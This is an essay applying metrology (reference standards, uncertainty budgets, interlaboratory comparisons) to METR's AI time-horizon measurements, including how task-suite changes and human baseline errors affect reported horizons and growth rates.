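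An AI equivalent needs a scale that doesn't depend on human time or on which models pass which benchmarks. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes one based on the theory of computation. An AI system sees the start of a sequence, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and must say what comes next. The difficulty is the number of bits in the shortest hint that leads a reference machine to the answer, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the machine then takes. For example, a hint that the machine would generate one time in 1,024 counts as ten bits, and 1,024 steps add another ten. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the answer, so the meaning of equal steps on the scale is fixed before anyone takes the test.

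The reference machine is itself a small language model, and the choice of machine affects the results. Hernández-Orallo tested twelve AI systems and fitted a curve to each one's results. These are the difficulties, in bits, at which the fitted success rate fell to a third with two of the reference machines:

| AI system | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 178 |
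| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 125 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is about 1.8 times as high as Haiku in both columns, as we would expect if the machines differed only in the size of their unit. But it is twice as high as Flash-Lite in one column and 1.4 times in the other, and the order of Haiku and Flash-Lite reverses. Some of this may be chance, because the first column comes from only 51 test items and the second from 38, but for now the scale doesn't pass Regnault's test.

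Hernández-Orallo also reports a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI across ten systems. The correlation shows that the two scales put the systems in a broadly similar order, but it doesn't test the spacing between systems.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is another candidate. Ho and colleagues examined three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models trained by the same recipe at different scales. If every tenfold increase in compute were an equal step in capability, it should have raised the index by about the same amount in each generation. Their estimated slopes work out to gains of 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 units. Four models per generation are too few to tell whether the difference is real, and the researchers were suspicious of the third figure.

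The most useful next experiment would be to give the same few dozen AI systems a fresh set of human-timed tasks, a separate collection of benchmarks and a test like Hernández-Orallo's, then compare the gaps between systems on each. The systems would have to include the strongest available, because the claims about acceleration are about them. If the gaps agreed, people could compare rates of progress over the tested range with some confidence.

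Lewis isn't optimistic. Thermometer liquids all expand roughly in proportion to temperature, so their scales differ only modestly, whereas AI progress is close to a straight line on the ECI and exponential when measured in hours. Physicists could also use Kelvin's theory to choose between scales. Lewis allows that the regular relationship between compute and prediction error might one day lead to a similar theory for AI, but nobody has one yet.

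## Do the human reference times stay fixed?

From 1889 to 2019 the kilogram was the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. The BIPM's staff took it out only a few times to compare it with its official copies and with those held by member states. In the comparison of 1988 to 1992, they found that the copies had on average gained about 50 micrograms relative to the prototype over a century. That is roughly the mass of a fingerprint, too little to matter in everyday trade, but national laboratories could detect it easily.

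Nobody could tell whether the prototype or the copies had changed. Cleaning might have worn the prototype away slightly, the copies might have picked up something from the air, or all of them might have changed by different amounts. The prototype was exactly one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had become heavier, even if the prototype had really become lighter. In 2014 the bureau compared them again and found that its working weights had drifted about 35 micrograms from the prototype in the two decades since the last check.

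Insulin began with a much less stable reference. In 1922 researchers in Toronto measured its strength by finding the dose that lowered a fasting rabbit's blood sugar enough to cause convulsions. Rabbits vary, so laboratories using the same definition got units of different sizes. The British physiologist Henry Dale prepared a stable powder to replace the rabbit as the reference, and from 1925 one international unit was the activity of an eighth of a milligram of it. Laboratories still injected animals, but they gave some the powder and others the product they were testing. If a laboratory's rabbits were unusually sensitive, they reacted more strongly to both, so the comparison came out about the same.

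A batch of powder eventually runs out. The World Health Organization (WHO), which now maintains these units, has several laboratories test each replacement against the current batch before it runs out. Their results give the new batch a value in the old units. The second insulin standard, in 1935, was much purer than the first, with 22 units in a milligram instead of eight, but a patient's dose in units stayed the same. Each replacement adds a small error that carries over to later batches, but it lets the unit stay in use after the old batch is gone.

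METR's time horizon relies on a group of people for its reference, which makes it more like the rabbits than the powder.

### The people METR timed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) describes the people whose times set the scale as knowing the field but not the particular project. METR asked such people to work as quickly as possible and, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, paid them extra for speed or success.

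The description fits a wide range of people. Most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top hundred universities, but a leading engineer at an AI company would probably be faster. METR says the people who did its software tasks had more experience than those who did the machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. If the mix of these tasks in the suite changes, the average experience of the people whose times set the scale changes too.

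METR also did not get all its times in the same way. It used a separate procedure for the 66 shortest tasks. Another five tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. *WeirdML time horizons* points out that the people METR timed on those five could use AI assistance.

However, a recorded time can't drift as platinum can. If engineers needed two hours for a task in 2024, METR can keep calling it a two-hour task for as long as the suite exists. The risk comes when METR adds tasks and has to time different people. Suppose the new recruits need a quarter less time than the old ones would have. A task that would have counted as 40 hours then goes into the suite as 30, and every AI system that completes it gets less credit than it should.

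The tasks can also become easier for AI while the human times stay the same, if a developer trains a model on the solutions. METR guards against this by keeping about 85% of the suite private. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that removing the public tasks moved most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it lost its high scores on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. A more likely explanation than training on the solutions is that a handful of tasks strongly affects the horizon of a very capable model.

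### Why only successful attempts count

METR ignores the time people spend on attempts that fail. Many of these attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and someone who gives up after an hour hasn't shown that the task takes an hour. But ignoring failures also discards information about how long the task takes. If two people finish a task in four and six hours and a third gives up after eight, METR's geometric mean is √(4 × 6), or about 4.9 hours. The third person might have finished eventually, but only after more than eight hours. Even counting their time as exactly eight raises the mean to about 5.8.

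When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. But METR thinks its recorded times probably overstate how long the work takes an expert, because the people it timed were new to the tasks. The two biases work in opposite directions, so METR's horizons aren't necessarily too low by that much, but nobody has shown that the biases cancel out.

METR also makes little use of how often people succeeded, arguing that those people had weak incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that imperfect data on human success are still better than a fixed 50% threshold. It proposes defining the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

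The proposal usefully compares AI with what people actually manage. But people who are free to give up will fail more of the long tasks, so AI can overtake them on those tasks without being very reliable itself. The measured rate of progress would then depend partly on how patient the people were. Under METR's choice, people's patience doesn't determine the success rate an AI system has to reach, although it still affects which times METR can record.

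### When nobody has done the task

METR estimates how long a task takes a human when nobody attempted it or everyone who did failed. It did this for 29% of the 228 tasks. Usually a researcher makes the estimate, sometimes after consulting an expert in the subject. For some tasks, METR instead uses the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

People are most likely to fail hard tasks, and long tasks are the most expensive to time. As Cotra notes, METR therefore has to guess the human time more often for long tasks than for short ones. METR timed people on the tasks at the bottom of the scale, but it relies more on experts' estimates toward the top.

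The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 rely on estimates even more. A METR staff member reports that METR had formal baselines for only three tasks, all relatively easy to verify. The part of the scale that now matters most, because the best models are there, has the fewest measured human times.

Estimates still have some value. METR can check how good its estimators are on tasks that were later timed, and about 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. This is a calibration in the metrologist's sense, but it works only for tasks that somebody has finished, and it doesn't show how well the same experts would judge a 200-hour task. Engineers often underestimate how long their own projects will take, but the tasks with the longest estimates probably include some that experts overestimated. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

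### The change of suite in January 2026

METR's first suite had 170 tasks that took people from a couple of seconds to about eight hours. By late 2025, METR needed harder tasks to measure the best models. Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced the original version in January 2026, had 228 tasks. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR added tasks with longer human times and removed some that were flawed.

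The same AI models got different horizons on the new suite. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The 57% drop was from about nine minutes to about four, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to about 212. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from roughly 15 times as long as that GPT-4 version's to roughly 55 times as long.

When a country changes from yards to metres, anyone can convert the old records by multiplying every length by the same factor. No single factor converts Time Horizon 1.0 into 1.1, because the factor is about 0.4 for one model and 1.55 for another. METR had replaced its reference standard with one that changed the ratios between models' horizons as well as their sizes. The choice of tasks alone can easily move a horizon by a factor of two, so changes this large aren't surprising, but they would be unacceptable in a new batch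 of insulin standard.

The new suite also changed the trend, which is supposed to be the more trustworthy result. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which adds about three-quarters of a doubling per year. Someone comparing forecasts from December 2025 and February 2026 could have read this as faster AI progress, although much of the difference came from the change of tasks.

METR handled part of the change as a metrologist would. It gave the new suite its own version number, reran a range of models and kept the old series available beside the new one. But it didn't remeasure the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which have results only from version 1.0, so any chart that starts in 2019 has to combine results from both versions.

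Version numbers also work only if they cover every change. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the horizons of recent models up to 20% too long. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, but METR still called the version 1.1. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the model's horizon as 12 hours and then quotes METR's Joel Becker putting it at about 14.5. A reader can't tell from the article that METR had corrected the figure between the two estimates.

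### Past the end of the scale

A bathroom scale that goes up to 150 kg can show that a gorilla weighs more than 150 kg, but not how much more. Tests of AI have a similar limit, though what happens when a model reaches it differs between tests. Lee's example of an ordinary benchmark is MMLU, the large multiple-choice test that Epoch also uses. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is too narrow a range to separate them.

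METR's scale has no maximum score for models to cluster under. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. When the model starts completing the longest tasks too, the estimate becomes very uncertain, especially upwards, because nothing in the data limits how high it can go.

This had begun to happen with Opus 4.6 in February. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Its 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, although the longest task in the suite was only about 30 hours. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to eight or 20 hours.

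In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, and METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in the same update. "At least 16 hours" is good enough for somebody who needs to know whether a model can do a day's work, but it is much less useful for calculating a growth rate, because the true figure could be 17 hours or 70.

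METR published results from its extended suite in November, more than six months after that warning. If horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported in that update, they would have more than tripled over that time.

Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Having the usual four people attempt a 200-hour task would cost at least $40,000, and some of them would fail. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

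Cotra also doubts that one person's working time still means much for such tasks. Splitting a one-hour debugging job among several people would only slow it down, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can finish a month-long project sooner by writing a plan and dividing up the work, and some of the planning would help even a person working alone. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any length, and a 500-hour horizon would add little to a 100-hour one.

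One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested using the calendar time a large team would need. This might better measure how hard a long project is, but it would be a new reference. A project that takes one person 1,000 hours might take a team three weeks, and the ratio between the two would differ from project to project. METR would have to measure both times for a range of tasks before it could put them on the same chart.

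### What an overlap rule would require

The WHO's procedure suggests measuring a new suite of AI tasks against the old one while the old one still works. METR already does part of this. Its November suite kept nearly all the earlier tasks, so results from models in the middle of the scale can be used to connect the old tasks with the new ones.

Work on a new suite has to start early enough to finish before the old suite's estimates become unreliable. METR could, for instance, start when the best model's horizon reaches a quarter of the longest task. The longest task was 30 hours, so that point was 7.5 hours, which the best models passed between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, METR would have had about seven months before it reached 30 hours, and somewhat less before the estimates became unreliable.

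METR would then run the same models on both suites with the same scaffold and limits. In January it changed the tasks and the software for running the agents at about the same time, which makes it harder to say why a horizon changed. Some of the models should have publicly available weights, because a company can withdraw a model that only it hosts. Anyone can store a downloaded model and run it again in ten years, much as a laboratory keeps ampoules of a reference material in a freezer.

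Overlap between people matters just as much, and METR has published less about it. Dale's powder worked because the same rabbits could react to both the old material and the new. METR could similarly ask new recruits to do some old tasks as well, without telling them the recorded times. If they typically took 45 minutes on tasks that the suite lists as one hour, METR would multiply their times on the new tasks by 4/3. This would also test ErnestScribbler's suspicion that stronger people worked on the harder tasks.

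The check would be fairly cheap because the old tasks can be short. Twenty people doing five one-hour tasks each would cost about $5,000 at METR's minimum rate, less than one person's attempt at a 160-hour task. Experts who estimate the length of new tasks could be checked in the same way, by estimating old tasks whose times they haven't seen. Neither check would be perfect. For example, someone 25% faster than average over an hour may not be 25% faster over five weeks, when planning and persistence matter more.

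Finally, METR would have to publish how the two suites compare, even if the result is inconvenient. If all the models' horizons change by about the same factor, a single conversion is enough to preserve the unit. If they change by very different factors, as they did in January, the new suite measures a somewhat different quantity and should start a new series. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with time horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A plot of human time against difficulty for AI would show whether the new tasks follow the same line as the old ones.

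### Can people who use AI still supply the baseline?

METR's scale assumes that evaluators can find out how long a task takes a person. Most programmers now work with AI, so that time depends on which AI they use.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how much difference this can make. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, so the 1.8-fold speedup may not hold for other work. But if METR defined task length as the time people need with the latest AI, the length of this task would have fallen from eight hours to 4.4, even though the task itself was unchanged.

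A horizon measured that way could stay the same while AI improved quickly. If agents became able to do tasks twice as long, but assistants halved the time people needed for those tasks, the published figure would not change. In the extreme case, an assistant could do the whole task alone, and the human time would fall to the few minutes needed to write a request and check the answer. The evaluator would then be comparing one AI system with another, even though the reference time would still be labeled as human.

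METR could insist that people work without AI, which would keep new times comparable with most of the old ones. But fewer people are willing to do so. In METR's studies of software developers, some didn't want to do their tasks without AI. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and they may be out of practice. A programmer who has used an AI assistant every day for two years might need longer to work alone than the same programmer did in 2024. If so, new tasks would go into the suite with times that are too long, and horizons would rise even if AI agents hadn't improved. Nobody has measured this effect, but having people repeat some of the old tasks would reveal it.

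METR's researchers are also looking for ways to avoid collecting new human times. One is to have AI systems estimate how long a task would take a person, after calibrating them on tasks that people have already done. Such a system could rate thousands of tasks cheaply and would give the same answers every year, as long as nobody updated the model. For the longest tasks, though, there would be few human times to calibrate it on, so its estimates would be guesses, as those of METR's experts already are.

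Another possibility is to let people use one particular AI model and never change it. The reference would then be a skilled person with, say, a named open-weight model from 2026, and that model would be part of the definition of the measurand. To connect the new scale to the old one, METR would need to time some tasks both with and without the model while it can still find people willing to work without AI.

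## How large is the measurement error, and is all of it counted?

Cotra reports that METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than twelve times the bottom, but the interval covers mainly the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite. METR calculates it as if every human reference time were exactly right, so it leaves out any error in those times.

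### How laboratories add up their errors

Until the 1980s, national laboratories had no common way of stating uncertainty. Some added up every possible error and reported the worst case, while others listed random and systematic errors separately and left the customer to combine them. In the late 1970s the BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 of these laboratories, and the work that followed led to the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) contains the 1995 text of the GUM with minor corrections.

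The GUM describes two ways to evaluate an error. Type A uses statistics on repeated readings, and Type B uses anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or an expert's judgment. The laboratory expresses both results as standard deviations, called standard uncertainties, so that it can combine them in one calculation.

Suppose a technician weighs a stone ten times and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.6 g. Averaging ten readings reduces the uncertainty by a factor of √10, so the mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.19 g. The manufacturer says the balance may also be wrong by up to 0.5 g in either direction. If every error in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 0.5/√3, or 0.29 g. The weight used to calibrate the balance has a certified uncertainty of 0.2 g at a coverage factor of two, so its standard uncertainty is 0.1 g.

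The technician combines these by taking the root of the sum of their squares:

*u* = √(0.19² + 0.29² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.36 g.

The combined uncertainty is 0.36 g, less than the 0.58 g that simple addition would give, because independent errors rarely all fall in the same direction. Multiplying 0.36 g by a coverage factor of two gives the figure for the certificate, about ±0.7 g with roughly 95% confidence.

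Squaring gives the largest error most of the influence. A perfect calibration weight would only reduce the combined uncertainty from 0.36 g to 0.35 g, so a laboratory that wants a better result should buy a better balance. Weighing the stone a thousand times wouldn't help much either, since the balance would be wrong by the same amount each time.

Under the GUM, a laboratory should also correct its result for any known bias before drawing up the budget, and then include the uncertainty of the correction. The budget doesn't cover mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point or a software bug, which the laboratory has to find and fix.

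### When experts' stated errors are too small

Type B evaluations depend on people knowing how wrong they might be. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff checked how well physicists had done this. Constants such as the speed of light don't change, and later measurements are usually far more accurate, so anyone can check an old value against a newer one to see whether its stated uncertainty was large enough. Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists had consistently understated their errors, much as people in psychological experiments are overconfident about their estimates.

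In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,796 km/s, give or take 4. By 1941 he had changed this to 299,776, with the same uncertainty. The true figure is about 299,792, so the new value was off by four times its stated uncertainty and was less accurate than the old one. Several experiments in between had agreed with one another, and all were too low. One common explanation for such runs is that physicists search hard for mistakes when their result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop once it agrees.

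These were careful people measuring a well-defined quantity with instruments they had built themselves. There is little reason to expect AI evaluators to do better with a quantity that is harder to define, and no exact value will later become available for checking their measurements of GPT-5.

METR could still run a weaker version of the check whenever it replaces its task suite, by counting how many models' new horizons fall inside their old 95% intervals. Since the suites share many tasks, nearly all the new horizons should fall inside. If many fall outside, the old intervals were too narrow.

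### What METR's interval includes

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which simulates repeating the whole experiment by resampling the existing data. METR draws task families at random from the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then recalculates the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

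This is a Type A evaluation, and a sensible one for the error that METR considers the largest. In March 2026 Alexander Barry reviewed the main sources of error for METR and concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and they differ in subject and messiness. The kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length therefore have a large effect on the result, often a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6's interval is wider than that because the model was near the limit of what the suite can measure.

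But an error that is the same in every repetition doesn't widen the interval. If METR lists a nine-hour task as 18 hours, the computer uses 18 hours each time it draws that task. METR also fits a curve of the same shape in every repetition, so any error from the choice of shape doesn't widen the interval either.

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard curve. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were shorter than METR's, by up to 35%. Using one slope for all models, which predicted held-out results best, gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

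METR's standard curve is sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. The fitting procedure picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which it does by minimizing a total penalty. Each result adds minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure given a 50% chance adds 0.7, while one given a chance of one in a thousand adds 6.9. So when a strong model occasionally fails a five-minute task, a shallower curve that gives such failures a higher probability lowers the total penalty. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, there are few results on long tasks to counteract this.

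The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March also made the curves slightly too shallow, because the software penalized steep slopes, a common technique called regularization. METR calculated the 12-hour figure after the correction, so the mistake doesn't belong in that figure's budget. But it shows how easily an error of up to 20% can go unnoticed when the stated interval spans a factor of twelve.

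The 40% drop in Opus 4.6's horizon when the public tasks are removed is another example of what happens when the mix of tasks changes. METR's bootstrap already simulates such changes, so listing the drop as a separate source of error would count the same uncertainty twice. It would be a bias to correct only if Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks, which the company denies.

### Errors in the human times

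Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. When several people had done the same task, about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's average. Experts' estimates, with their factor of four, are even less accurate. For example, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's dataset lists the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

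Such errors largely cancel out in the middle of the scale, where some tasks are listed as too long and others as too short. They don't cancel out at the top, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest in the suite if its time is an overestimate. Some of the tasks listed at 16 hours really take eight, and a model that completes them gets credit for 16. METR has few tasks with the opposite error to balance these, such as a 30-hour task listed at 15, because few tasks that long have been written.

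To find out how much this matters, Barry used a technique called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds error to the human times because the existing error can't be removed. Barry's program multiplied the times by random factors about as large as the errors already in the data, recalculated the horizon, and repeated this many times with different amounts of error. On the fitted trend, adding as much error as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.57. Extrapolating back to zero error means dividing by the same factor, which reduces the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

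That 36% cut is very uncertain. In individual simulations, the extra error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Barry roughly estimates a 30% reduction for the strongest models, but anything from zero to 60% remains possible. A cruder test changed every task time listed above eight hours to exactly eight. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons.

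The same errors that raise the 50% horizon lower the 80% horizon. Removing them raises Opus 4.6's 80% horizon slightly, from about 70 minutes to 76. Its 50% horizon is about ten times its 80% horizon in the published figures, but six times after the adjustment. The model is probably somewhat more dependable on short tasks, and less capable on very long ones, than METR's chart suggests.

When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the models' intervals became only 14% wider. If that 14% applies on a log scale, Opus 4.6's interval would widen from 5.3–66 hours to roughly 4.4–79 hours.

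The increase is so small because errors that differ from task to task average out. In METR's data, one person's time typically differs from the task's average by a factor of about 2.2. The geometric mean of four people's times is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. If a horizon depends mainly on twenty such tasks with independent errors, averaging leaves an error of about 9%.

If METR's testers as a group are slower or faster than the experts they are supposed to represent, hiring more of them doesn't help, just as weighing the stone more often doesn't correct the balance. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be about five hours or 28 hours.

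Nobody knows whether METR's testers are that unrepresentative. METR hired most of them from a fairly narrow group, so a 2.3-fold error may be too pessimistic. METR could find out by having a second, independently recruited group do the whole suite, but it has never done this.

### An uncertainty budget for Claude Opus 4.6

METR hasn't published an uncertainty budget of the kind the GUM requires, but its figures and ErnestScribbler's are enough to sketch one. The sketch illustrates how the errors compare in size, but people should still quote METR's interval.

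Errors in a time horizon multiply, but the GUM's formula is for errors that add. The budget therefore uses natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. An error of a factor of two in either direction then becomes plus or minus 0.69.

Before combining the errors, we need a central estimate. Correcting for noise in the human times would lower the horizon by about 36%, and counting failed human attempts would raise it by 28–47%. If both corrections apply to Opus 4.6 and don't affect each other, the result is between roughly 9 hours 45 minutes and 11 hours 15 minutes. That is close enough to METR's figure of 12 hours to keep it as the central estimate, although the two corrections may well interact.

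The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans a factor of 12.5, whose natural logarithm is 2.52. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side, so dividing by 3.92 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.64. For the curve, if every result within the 1.5-fold range is equally plausible, the standard uncertainty is the logarithm of 1.5, 0.41, divided by √12, or 0.12. The last entry uses the logarithm of the 2.3-fold shift in human times, 0.83, as one standard uncertainty.

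| Source of error | Evidence | Standard uncertainty (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks and luck in the runs | METR's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.64 |
| Shape of the curve | 1.5-fold range in Barry's comparison | 0.12 |
| *These two combined* | | *0.65* |
| Error shared by all human times | 2.3-fold shift, from ErnestScribbler | 0.83 |
| *All three combined* | | *1.06* |

With a coverage factor of two, the combined uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the shape of the curve is 2 × 0.65, or about 1.31. Converted back from logarithms, that is a factor of 3.7 in either direction, or a range of about 3 to 44 hours. The choice of tasks alone would give a factor of 3.6, so the choice of curve adds little. METR's interval is lopsided and extends higher than this one, because the suite rules out values well below 12 hours more easily than values well above it.

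Adding the shared error in human times raises the uncertainty to a factor of about 8 in each direction, giving a range of 1.5 to 100 hours. This shared error is the largest entry in the error budget, and METR's interval doesn't include it.

The uncertainty in the human times is also the entry with the least evidence behind it. If its standard uncertainty were a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.3, the total would be a factor of about 4.7 either way instead of 8. When one judged figure makes up most of a budget, the coverage factor is also doubtful, because a coverage factor of two gives about 95% only if the combined error roughly follows a bell curve. UKAS's *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024), the British accreditation body's guide for laboratories, covers this case in an appendix. The manufacturer's specification at least limits the error of a greengrocer's balance,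 but nothing similar limits how unrepresentative METR's testers could be.

Treating errors as independent can also overstate their combined effect. Multiplying the reductions Barry found for Opus 4.6, 35% for the curve, 40% for the public tasks and 36% for noise, would leave a horizon of about three hours. But when Barry calculated the noise adjustment on the private tasks alone, four curves gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. The reductions overlap because removing the noise had already removed most of the disagreement between the curves. These results are still at the very bottom of METR's interval, while most of Barry's individual changes stay well inside it. An analyst who made all the changes at once could defend each one, but would report less than half of METR's figure.

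### Why the growth rate is more certain than the horizons

The budget applies to a single horizon. The doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's check, is much better protected against an error that all the human times share. If they are all too long by the same factor, *c*, then for every model

ln *h*(measured) = ln *c* + ln *h*(true).

METR gets its doubling time in two stages, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains. It first calculates a horizon for each model, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date. The doubling time depends only on the line's slope, so it is unaffected by the term ln *c*, which moves the whole line up or down. But a single model's horizon read off the chart includes the full error.

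In a forecast, an error in the measured horizon shifts the date at which AI is expected to reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach any given horizon a little over four months earlier or later than the chart implies. At the older doubling time of seven months, the shift is a little over eight months. The 8-fold error from the budget is about 11 months at the current pace. That is accurate enough to forecast roughly when AI will handle month-long projects, if the trend continues, but not for an employer to decide whether to give Opus 4.6 a two-day task. Two days is well within the budget's range of possible horizons, which also includes an hour and a half.

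Shared errors also matter when people compare two models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which *how to game the metr plot* cites as a sign that there isn't enough data for reliable conclusions. That interval overlaps heavily with the one for Opus 4.6. However, both models attempted the same tasks, with the same human times, so if the suite overstates one model's ability, it probably overstates the other's too, and the comparison can still show which is more capable. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally capable.

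METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals don't show how much of the error two models share. It could draw a random set of tasks, recalculate both models' horizons from that set, record their ratio, and repeat. The interval for the ratio would usually be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Readers mostly want to know how much better the new model is than the last one, so the ratio and its interval would often be more useful to publish.

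A bias cancels only if it is the same for every model, and some known biases aren't. The regularization mistake made weak models' horizons too short and strong models' too long, which made the trend too steep. The effect was small, since Opus 4.6's horizon was too long by about a quarter of a doubling, compared with about seven and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

Noise in the human times is more of a problem for estimates of recent growth, because Barry found that it made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. On the current version of the suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours and Opus 4.6, which came out six months later, had one of 12 hours, a doubling every 3.4 months. With Barry's adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 5.4 months. The adjustment is very uncertain, and METR's trend is much steadier than a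 line through two models because it is fitted to many. Still, an error confined to the top of the scale can look like an acceleration, and the effect is larger when growth is measured over a shorter period.

If the harder tasks had stronger testers, that would distort the trend in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

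## Would a second laboratory get the same number?

METR could rerun its bootstrap any number of times without noticing a fault that affects every run. Such a fault usually goes unnoticed until somebody else measures the same AI system with different equipment and gets a different answer.

National metrology institutes had the same difficulty. Each one calculated the uncertainty of its own work, but a regulator abroad had little reason to believe the figure. In October 1999 the directors of institutes from 38 countries signed the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). The institutes agreed to accept one another's calibration certificates, provided they regularly measured the same things and published how far apart their results were.

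### How national laboratories check each other

In a key comparison, one institute sends an item, such as a steel weight, to each of the others. They measure it with their own equipment and submit a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's. The organiser checks whether the item has changed during the comparison, then calculates a reference value, often a weighted average of the results. The BIPM publishes each institute's difference from the reference value and the uncertainty of that difference.

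Suppose the reference value is 100 micrograms above one kilogram. Institute A reports 130 micrograms, and its difference from the reference value has an uncertainty of 40. Institute B reports 120, and its difference has an uncertainty of 10. B is closer, but only A agrees with the reference value within its uncertainty. B is off by twice its stated uncertainty, so it has probably missed a source of error.

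If a result looks wrong, the organiser asks the institute to check its arithmetic, but doesn't reveal how far off the result is or in which direction. This makes it harder to adjust a result until it agrees with the others, as physicists may have done when measuring the speed of light in the 1930s.

### How laboratories came to agree on a diabetes test

Blood can behave differently from one test to another, unlike a steel weight, which behaves in much the same way on every good balance. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Because the cells live for about four months, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, known as HbA1c, reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past two or three months.

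In 1993 a large North American trial showed that people with type 1 diabetes who kept their HbA1c near 7% had much less damage to their eyes, kidneys and nerves. Other doctors couldn't easily apply this result because laboratories measured HbA1c in different ways. Some separated hemoglobin molecules by electric charge and others used antibodies, and they didn't all count the same molecules. The same blood could give results several percentage points apart.

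From 1996 an American programme, the NGSP, used the trial's method as the reference. A small group of laboratories kept running it, and manufacturers adjusted their instruments to match its results. The method also counted some molecules that weren't HbA1c, but a 7% result now meant roughly what it had meant in the trial.

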